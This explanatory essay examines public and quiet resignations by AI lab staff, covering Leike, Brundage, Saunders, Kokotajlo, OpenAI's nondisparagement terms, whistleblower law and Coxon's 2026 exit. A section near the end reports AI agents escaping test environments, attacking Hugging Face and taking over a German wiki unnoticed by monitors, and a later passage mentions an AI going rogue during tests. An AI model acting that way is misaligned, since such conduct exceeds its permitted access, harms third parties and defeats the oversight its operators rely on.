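# Public and quiet resignations by safety staff at AI labs

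## What makes a departure loud or quiet

Frontier labs build the most capable AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They all employ safety staff, who test new models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at planning a biological attack, study how to train models that do what people intend (alignment research), and advise executives on policy and on whether a model is fit to release. Many safety staff have resigned since early 2024. Some explained their concerns in public, while others left with thanks or in silence, and people who care about AI risk have argued ever since about which does more good. The resignation that reached the most people was Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic in September 2026. It is part of the same debate, although Coxon worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, and not on safety.

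Outsiders treat these departures as evidence because they have little other information about what happens inside the labs. In 2024 a group of current and former lab employees signed an open letter, which Saunders (2024) reprinted in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but had only weak duties to share any of it with governments and no duty to share it with anyone else. Safety researchers have seen some of what the public cannot, so when one resigns, people want to know why.

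A departure alone is poor evidence, though, so much depends on what the person leaving says. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, counted at least eight safety researchers who had left OpenAI within a few months. A cluster like that is suggestive, but people also quit for money, from exhaustion, or because they have a better idea elsewhere. Leopold Aschenbrenner is usually listed among the departures, but OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking information (Fortune, 2024).

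A loud exit is a resignation in which the person publicly criticises the employer or warns about its work, either when they leave or soon after. A quiet exit is one in which the person gives no public explanation, or gives one without criticism.

### Exit, voice and what a statement can do

The standard terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A member who dislikes where an organisation is heading can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). An ordinary resignation is only exit, while a loud one combines exit with voice. The leaver complains to the public as much as to the employer, and leaving gives the complaint its weight. Hirschman also saw why some people keep talking after they go. A customer who stops buying a bad brand of soap is no longer affected by it, but someone who leaves an organisation whose work affects everybody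 still lives with the results. A researcher who thinks OpenAI may build something catastrophic would still be exposed to the catastrophe after resigning.

The statement itself can give a reason for leaving, criticise the employer, warn about the whole industry without singling out the employer, or disclose facts that the company has kept private. Only disclosure is ordinarily whistleblowing, which means giving specific, usually non-public information about wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. Reasons, criticism and warnings don't require secrets, so a leaver can offer all of them and still honour a confidentiality obligation, the duty not to reveal a company's non-public information that usually outlasts the job. Some contracts also forbid criticism, as OpenAI's exit papers did until May 2024. A departure is loud if the statement includes criticism or a warning, and quiet if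 it gives only a reason.

### Sutskever and Leike, May 2024

Two departures from OpenAI come close to a controlled comparison. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike co-led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Both announced their resignations on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

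Sutskever's departure from OpenAI was quiet and warm. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and ...". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do most valuable work better than people can.) He said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally, and the next month he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

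It also left out much of what he had thought of the company's leadership. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn evidence from October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever discusses a 52-page memo he sent to the independent members of OpenAI's board before they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he testified that he had thought dismissal was the right response. Altman returned within days after the staff revolted, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the firing.

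The farewell may still have been sincere. Asked under oath why he left, Sutskever said that he "had a big new vision" which suited a new company better. The memo was mostly about how Altman treated his executives, and much of its material came from one of them, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Sutskever said the episode had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge. When he testified, he still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he was not a disinterested witness then either. But he had voiced his criticism forcefully in private, and nobody could have learned that from his parting post.

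Leike at first wrote only "I resigned," and readers spent three days interpreting it. His exit became loud on Friday 17 May, when he published a thread on X.

Leike began his case in the thread by writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He thought far more effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring, robustness against attack, alignment and societal impact among the neglected areas. This explains his resignation and criticises his employer. It is also a judgement about how much effort is enough, which no outsider could check.

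Leike's complaint about computing power was much more concrete. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he wrote, and the research was getting harder to do. He didn't mention what made this damaging, which was that OpenAI had promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" when it launched. Four days after the thread, Kahn published the accounts of half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it had never received anything close to that share and that leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Five of them backed Leike's account and said the trouble grew worse after the fight over Altman's firing. One disagreed about the timing and said the shortage went back to the team's beginning.

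The pledge was ambiguous. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. On that last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, though it then dissolved the team that was waiting for the chips. A *New Yorker* investigation two years later, which Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, gave better numbers. Four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, and one researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved the better hardware for products that made money. Leike raised the matter with Murati, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The 1% to 2% is a share of the company's whole compute, while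 the pledge covered only what it had secured by July 2023, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Leike was right about computing power, and if anything he understated the problem.

Leike then wrote the widely quoted line that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." It is the broadest charge in the thread and the hardest to test, because he named no product, decision or person. He also called building smarter-than-human machines inherently dangerous, a warning that applies to every lab. He ended by urging OpenAI's employees to change its culture from within, so he was still trying to persuade the colleagues he had just left.

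Leike's famous thread disclosed very little, so he was a critic but not really a whistleblower. The shortage of compute was news to most readers, but he gave no figures or documents. The specifics reached the public through anonymous colleagues, who told Kahn that they feared for their jobs or their equity.

### What OpenAI did next

Altman replied the same day, saying Leike was right and OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, later wrote a longer post explaining their strategy in response to questions raised by Leike's departure. They pointed to OpenAI's record of warning about AGI and its framework for assessing dangerous models, promised rigorous testing and "world-class security", and said it would be fine if meeting the company's safety bar delayed releases. The complaint about computing power was the only one they could have answered with a number,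 but they did not mention it or the 20% pledge.

By then the Superalignment team was gone, and OpenAI had told its roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them across the company. Critics took this as confirmation of everything Leike had said. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the case for the reassignment seriously. OpenAI's stated aim was to put these researchers inside its wider research arm rather than keep them separate. Holmes still thought the critics had good reason to be sceptical.

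Only timing connects Leike's thread to two later changes in OpenAI's safety oversight. On 28 May the board created a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as one of its four directors, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Fortune (2024) reported this alongside the departures, and many people inferred that the departures had prompted it. OpenAI's (2024) announcement doesn't mention Leike or anyone else who had left. It does mention that OpenAI had just begun training its next frontier model, which could be reason enough for a review. Altman left the committee in September (Morris, 2024).

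The compute pledge is better documented. In July a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour the 20% commitment. The letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, cites a news report on the Sutskever and Leike resignations in its footnotes. OpenAI replied that it stood by the pledge. On 1 August, in a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman restated it as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". That wording is easier to satisfy than the original, since almost any team can describe some of its work as safety. The departures helped prompt the senators' question and OpenAI's response, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to the thread and how much to Kahn's anonymous sources.

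Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. In a post that Fortune (2024) quoted, he wrote that he was excited "to continue the superalignment mission" and that his new team would work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge directly) and on automating alignment research. So he had lost confidence in one company's priorities, but not in doing safety research at a company that builds frontier models. A cynic could add that he had just embarrassed his next employer's main rival. That is a fair reason to discount his general remarks about culture, but not his claim about compute, which other people confirmed.

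### Was Miles Brundage's exit loud?

Miles Brundage had spent more than six years at OpenAI and was its Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness when he announced his resignation in October 2024. Unlike Leike, he explained his decision at length, giving several reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He could not publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He wrote that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry, and that he had helped write OpenAI's own, "but for me the constraints have become too much." He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, because he thought people were right to distrust policy ideas from those with money at stake. And he had already told executives and the board what he thought the gaps were.

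He then said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He immediately softened this by adding that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find it controversial, and that being unready today is different from being off track.

The rest of the post is friendly to OpenAI. Brundage called it an exciting place to work and advised most people who could get a job there to take it. OpenAI had offered his next project funding and early access to models, and the company would have no right to review what he published. He had not decided whether to accept. He thanked Sam Altman, among others, for comments on earlier drafts.

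Readers disagreed about what Brundage's post meant. Fortune (2024) combined the news with a former colleague's copyright allegations and found "serious questions" about OpenAI's culture and direction. Obsolete's *End of an Era* looked for hidden frustration in the post. One possible reading was that Brundage had finished telling executives what to do because they had stopped listening. The article also suggested that he might hold back because open criticism, though it puts pressure on a company, discourages safety-minded people from joining, which is a real loss if the company's leaders can still be persuaded. It allowed, too, that he might have few complaints. Other readers took him at his word and pointed out that none of his stated reasons was an objection to OpenAI's safety policies.

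His exit was loud, but only just. His criticism of OpenAI was mild and mostly hedged, but his warning was clear. His job was to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, and he said publicly that it was not ready. That is still a warning even if the chief executive would agree with it. People who call the exit quiet are mostly responding to his tone.

His later work fits the post closely. He had written that he wanted to work out how companies could credibly demonstrate safety without giving away valuable secrets, and he went on to found the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier labs. He has since written more harshly about OpenAI than he did in his farewell, and some readers now interpret the farewell in that light. That seems a little unfair, because he stated his views fairly plainly at the time.

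### William Saunders, from "no comment" to the Senate

William Saunders's resignation is hard to classify as loud or quiet. He worked at OpenAI for three years, most recently managing a team of four on Superalignment that studied the inner workings of language models, and resigned on 15 February 2024. He announced his departure later on the forum LessWrong, in *William_S's Shortform*. The post describes his research and gives the date he resigned, but not the reason. When a reader asked what had prompted him to post, he answered "No comment."

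Readers offered different explanations for his silence. Several inferred that a secret agreement prevented him from speaking. Another thought there might be no single scandal to reveal, only many subtle problems that added up. Another suggested that the cause was ordinary office politics and that he had nothing to leak. His silence was consistent with all of these explanations, and the contracts then in force at OpenAI made it even less informative, because someone leaving would have written the same post whether they were contented or frightened.

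Over the following months he said more and more. In June he signed the open letter on employees' right to warn the public. He said on a podcast that he had resigned because he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI". Tangermann reported the remark in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. At the end of August he published a long essay on principles for companies racing to build AGI. On 17 September, seven months after he left, he testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

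In that testimony, Saunders did all four things a statement can do. He explained that he left because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He criticised the company for repeatedly putting deployment ahead of rigour. He warned that the incentive to move fast applied to the entire industry. He also disclosed to the senators that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Because this disclosure was specific, concerned a danger and was made to people with the power to act on it, the testimony comes much closer to whistleblowing than anything Leike or Brundage published.

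He left quietly in February and had spoken publicly by September. Seven months is too long to count as "soon", so it makes more sense to call this a quiet exit that turned loud than one that was loud from the start. The change can only happen in that direction. Someone who leaves quietly can still speak later, once a contract loosens or a senator asks. After a loud exit, they can add to the statement, soften it or apologise for it, but they can't make their former employer or the next one forget it.

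Waiting to speak publicly can also mean speaking too late to help. OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team four months before Saunders told the Senate that the team had struggled for resources.

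## Nondisparagement terms and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Outsiders could infer little from Saunders's silence in the spring of 2024, partly because the exit papers OpenAI gave departing employees contained a nondisparagement clause. Such a clause forbids the signer to criticise a company, even when the criticism is true or rests on public information. Companies often include these clauses in severance deals and offer extra money to people who sign, but OpenAI offered nothing extra and threatened to take away what departing employees had already earned.

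### How the exit terms worked

Many OpenAI employees earned more from profit participation units, a form of equity that pays a share of the company's profits, than from their salaries. The units vested over time, and employees who resigned lost any that had not yet vested. That is normal, but at most companies vested equity is as safe as salary already paid.

OpenAI's onboarding papers required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. Few new employees gave this much thought. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past events, so even a careful reader had little reason to expect other terms.

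Departing OpenAI employees received a long and aggressive contract. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

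They also had much less than 60 days to decide, and most signed. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a follow-up story in which Piper described two cases where the papers expired after seven days. When one departing employee asked for another week, a company representative insisted on the original deadline. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

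After one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat from cancelling his units to blocking him from selling them. OpenAI was private, so its staff could sell units only at occasional tender offers, which the company ran and where it decided who could take part. Units that a person can never sell are worth very little to them, so the new threat was nearly as strong as the original. It also let OpenAI say truthfully that it had not cancelled anyone's equity.

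The joining papers required only a general release, so departing employees might have been able to avoid the nondisparagement terms by signing a plain release drafted by their own lawyer. But they would have had to notice this, find a lawyer and trust the lawyer's opinion with millions of dollars at stake, within a week.

### What Kokotajlo gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024. He told Vox that he had joined hoping the company would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but had gradually lost trust in its leaders. In a brief public explanation, he wrote that he had quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". Because he openly criticized the company, his resignation counts as public, though few people noticed it at first.

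After Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit papers, simeon_c, a LessWrong user, suggested that people who fund AI safety work should repay some of what this had cost him. Kokotajlo replied that the equity he had given up was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another reader that this meant he had given up about $85 for every $15 the family still had. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) put the equity at nearly $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had roughly $350,000 left.

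By refusing to sign, Kokotajlo kept the right to criticise the company, but he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. "I’m not sure what I’d want to say yet," he wrote, adding that media attention scared him a bit.

Accounts differ on whether Kokotajlo lost his vested equity. Piper wrote that he had to surrender it, while OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Most likely, he thought he had lost it, and OpenAI then promised under public pressure not to cancel it. The company later told former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. So he probably kept the equity, although he could not have known that he would when he refused to sign.

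His refusal was a costly signal, an act that people believe because someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to accept the loss. A leaver will refuse to sign only if the freedom to criticise OpenAI is worth more to them than the money they would give up. A contented leaver has little use for that freedom, so even a small loss is enough to make them sign. When the loss is most of a family's savings, only people who care a great deal about the freedom will refuse. A leaver can write "I am worried" without losing any money, so his refusal was better evidence of his concern than the sentence he posted.

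How convincing Kokotajlo's refusal is depends on how much he expected it to cost him. He wrote of "the equity I gave up", so he seems to have regarded it as gone, and getting it back later does not make the refusal less convincing. If he had thought there was only a 10% chance of losing $2 million, the expected cost would have been $200,000, which is still a lot of money but weaker evidence. Everyone who resigns loses their unvested equity, including people who are bored, so losing it shows how much someone wanted to leave, not how worried they were.

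A costly signal is evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong about AGI. Kokotajlo's refusal also preserved his option to criticize the company, and someone who simply disliked gag clauses could have refused without any special fear about AI. The refusal is therefore evidence of his fears only when combined with the reason he gave for quitting. The proposal to repay him also has a drawback, since a fund that reliably repaid people for refusing would make each refusal less costly and so less convincing. The fund would probably still be worth having, because outsiders would learn more from ten people who are free to speak than from one who has proved his sincerity.

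### Altman's apology and the release of former staff

Piper's first story came out on 17 May, the same day as Leike's thread. After publication, OpenAI sent her a statement saying it had never cancelled vested equity and would not if people declined to sign. Her sources at the company understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

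Altman apologised on X the next day. He acknowledged that the old exit documents had a provision about "potential equity cancellation", said that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that the company had already spent about a month fixing the documents and that any former employee who was worried could contact him.

On 22 May, Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on the apology. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity. The papers let OpenAI cancel the vested units of anyone who did not sign a release, reduce a dismissed employee's units to zero, and decide who could take part in tender offers. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested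 Altman knew about the terms.

The documents prove that Altman signed the terms, but not that he knew about them, since chief executives sign many things they haven't read. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it only about a month earlier. But company representatives were using it to press departing employees that same spring, so the people who handled departures clearly understood it. OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but that doesn't help its case much, because nearly everyone had given in to the threat and the company had no need to carry it out.

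OpenAI then went much further than Altman's first offer. It said it would drop nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It began notifying former staff in writing. Several confirmed privately that they had been released, but few said so publicly.

OpenAI did not say who had mutual agreements. The people who had them were probably a few senior figures, perhaps including Sutskever and the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic. If Sutskever had one, his warm farewell is even weaker evidence of what he thought. The company was also vague about tender offers. It said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and it did not expect this to change. Someone planning to criticise OpenAI might have wanted a promise rather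 than a prediction.

### Why the terms matter to people who never signed

By one count, at least 12 former OpenAI employees were working on AI policy in 2024 and six on safety evaluations. Readers of their work could not know who had signed the nondisparagement clause, or whether a mild judgement of OpenAI was honest. Some people thought the clause hardly affected these former employees, because such jobs rarely require disparaging a company and usually reward neutrality. That may be true of most of them.

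Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people leave a lab, half of them are worried about safety, and only worried people ever criticise the lab. If everyone is free to talk and 60% of the worried people do, 30 people speak up and 70 stay silent. Of those 70, 20 are worried, so the chance that a silent leaver is worried is about 29%. An outsider who initially put that chance at 50% should find the silence fairly reassuring.

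Now suppose the lab adds a nondisparagement clause, and only 10% of the worried speak. That leaves 95 silent people, of whom 45 are worried, so the probability that a silent leaver is worried is 45/95, or about 47%. The outsider now learns almost nothing from silence. In general, if a share *w* of leavers are worried and a share *s* of the worried speak, that probability is *w*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *ws*). As *s* falls towards zero, it returns to *w*, the outsider's estimate before anyone left.

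This also harms people who signed nothing. If half of these leavers signed and outsiders can't tell which half, the probability for any silent person is about 39%. A contented leaver who never saw the clause therefore seems more likely to have been worried than if nobody had signed. People who never signed can say publicly that they are free to criticise, as Cullen O'Keefe did after leaving OpenAI, but those who signed cannot explain why they don't do the same. OpenAI could also no longer point to quiet departures as a sign that people had left satisfied.

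### Anthropic's severance agreements

In mid-2024 a LessWrong user wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign secret nondisparagement agreements, citing private information he could not share. A former employee who had left in 2023 replied that nobody had offered him one. A current employee had checked his contract and found no such clause, but another reader pointed out that this proved little, because OpenAI's staff had not seen their clause until they left.

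Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed much of the claim that July. Anthropic had put nondisparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company now thought this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since June. People who had signed were free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

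McCandlish said Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. That is an important difference from OpenAI, where Kokotajlo risked most of what his family owned by refusing to sign. Someone who turns down severance pay loses only a bonus. But a secret agreement makes a former employee's silence about as hard for outsiders to interpret whether the company obtained it with a bonus or a threat. Anthropic also acted only after OpenAI's scandal.

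### The "Right to Warn" letter

Removing a nondisparagement clause leaves the confidentiality obligation in place. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", the open letter that Saunders signed. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because most cover people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers involved conduct that was not yet illegal.

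The signers asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity;
- to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

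OpenAI had already granted most of the first request. The last was far more ambitious, because it would let employees break confidentiality once they decided for themselves that the other channels had failed. A company could reasonably worry that an employee would misjudge this, or would reveal other confidential information along with the warning.

Kokotajlo helped organise the letter. He also told the *New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first there", a remark quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The accusation was general, and supporting it with internal details would have been risky because of his confidentiality obligation.

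### Does the law protect a public warning?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some frontier-lab employees who report catastrophic risks, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as those involving more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The final law covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pre-training researcher like Coxon would probably fall outside it. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, but the law does not protect them if they go to the press.

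The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people, including former employees and contractors, and the danger they report would not have to be catastrophic. They could report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to the public. No contract could waive these rights. Saunders's Senate testimony about OpenAI's security closely matches the kind of disclosure the bill would protect.

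The bill was not yet law in autumn 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In mid-October, the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, still listed a campaign to pass the original bill. New York's attorney general had also invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential portal (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

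Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the federal bill but find several gaps. A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response to a danger and calling it appropriate. The bill promises double back pay to people who suffer retaliation but does not mention equity, which makes up much of a lab employee's wealth. It also bars companies from enforcing a gag clause against a protected report, but not from writing one, so employees who don't know their rights or can't face a lawsuit may still obey a clause that no court would uphold. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy a securities rule that bans contracts that discourage reporting.

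Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects a general warning to the public. Gitau and colleagues note that protecting direct disclosure to the public would be unprecedented in the United States, though some other countries do it. They propose protecting it when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. Leike's thread might still not qualify, because he reported no specific danger.

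Someone who has signed no nondisparagement clause can legally criticize a company in public if they reveal no secrets, but they have little protection if the company retaliates. For most public resignations, the contract therefore matters more than whistleblower law. OpenAI's critics gained more when the company withdrew its exit terms in May 2024 than they would from either whistleblower statute.

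## The argument that public exits improve accountability

People who favour public resignations usually argue that outsiders cannot see how a frontier lab handles risk, and that someone who has just left can tell them something useful about it and is more likely to be believed than a press office. Somebody with power over the lab, perhaps a legislator or an investor, then acts on what they have heard. A resignation improves accountability in this way only if the warning is true, people believe it, and someone who hears it is able to act on it and does.

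Jacob Coxon's resignation is the best test of the argument because he had nearly every advantage, so if public exits improve accountability at all, the effect ought to be visible in his case. His audience was far larger than any earlier leaver's, colleagues still at the lab publicly agreed with him within a day, and AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers over the summer.

### Coxon's thread

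On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

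His most repeated line was that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. He added that executives admit to fear in private but use calmer language with the press, and that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The blogger paddo (2026) quotes both remarks in *I Agree With Jacob*.

Coxon had briefed the press in advance. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread went up, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. This looks more like an ordinary press embargo than the coordinated campaign sceptics took it for, and it shows only that he wanted people to hear him.

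### What outsiders could already see

By September 2026 outsiders knew quite a lot about how the labs were handling risk, and they had learned it from the labs and outside researchers, not from people who resigned. OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves announced that models had escaped their test environments and entered real computer systems, as PBS noted when it reported Coxon's exit. In the largest incident, about a thousand OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside researchers then found things OpenAI had missed. Its agents had also taken over a German wiki for two months, and two researchers discovered this by searching the internet after every monitoring system had missed it, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

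Searching the internet doesn't reveal how people work inside a lab, and the companies don't readily disclose it. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that when New York's city council questioned staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in October, none of them could put a number on the worst-case risk. Coxon told the same hearing that AI now writes most of the code at the labs and that staff no longer check it very carefully, which only an insider could have told the council.

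### Did he tell anyone anything new?

The main objection to the thread is that it contained nothing so concrete. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon identified no dangerous project, no ignored warning and no leader who should step down. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that general fear would produce "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing private about them. Krietzberg was right about the thread, in which Coxon criticises and warns but discloses almost nothing, even though much of the press called him a whistleblower.

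Coxon strengthened the objection the next day when he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This fits awkwardly with his charge that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he thinks that racing to build superintelligence is irresponsible however carefully a company takes each step. Anyone could reach that view by reading what the labs publish about their plans, and four months at Anthropic did not make him much more of an authority on it.

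He could report what his colleagues believed, though some of this was already public. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* recalls. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The newer claim was that executives are more frightened than they sound. That matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a company's reassurances, and an outsider would have trouble finding it out.

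Confidentiality obligations excuse some of the vagueness, since they cover details of unreleased models, but they don't excuse all of it. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 with an essay in the *New York Times* about the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor", and she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the promises to erode because the company was building an engine with "strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in Tech Brew's *One exit after another*). She was writing about a public decision, and people can check her prediction against what OpenAI does.

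David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, was also more specific when he explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* that October. He argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error but that this no longer worked, citing its failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during tests. He proposed that AI companies copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also reported the company's response. OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It had probably begun much of this after the break-ins, but journalists can at least ask about these commitments in six months. Anthropic replied to Coxon that its models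 had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

Coxon's defenders answer that a vague statement can make it easier for other people to speak. Forlini wanted more evidence from him but suggested that being light on detail might set an easier precedent for researchers who don't want to carry the burden of proof. Within days of Coxon's statement, three Anthropic researchers had backed his account, and Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team wrote, in a personal capacity, that the industry needed to slow down.

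Coxon's influence here is easy to overstate. More than 1,100 lab employees, including some of Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Robinson could cite the break-ins and may well have resigned anyway. The Anthropic researchers, however, were responding directly to Coxon, and their replies were more informative than his thread.

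### Hubinger, Marks and the question of belief

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability of this happening within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence that was clearly on track. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

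These replies confirmed less than many readers assumed. Hubinger agreed that staff hold the belief, but did not agree that Anthropic was irresponsible, and said it was trying its best. His estimate also covers ten years, while Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, little more than three years away. A belief can also be common inside a company and still be wrong. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the affair as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

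The equity Coxon gave up is some evidence that he was sincere. He told Axios that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any equity vests and that he left after four. He had not yet earned the equity, so giving it up is weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers. But someone who was just bored would probably have waited two more months, especially since an upcoming stock market listing might value the company at nearly $2 trillion.

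Leaving early also weakened the suspicion that Coxon was advertising. A common theory is that labs talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, but he pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had said that OpenAI took the danger less seriously than Anthropic did and had suggested a ban that would hurt both companies, so it is hard to read the thread as a sales pitch.

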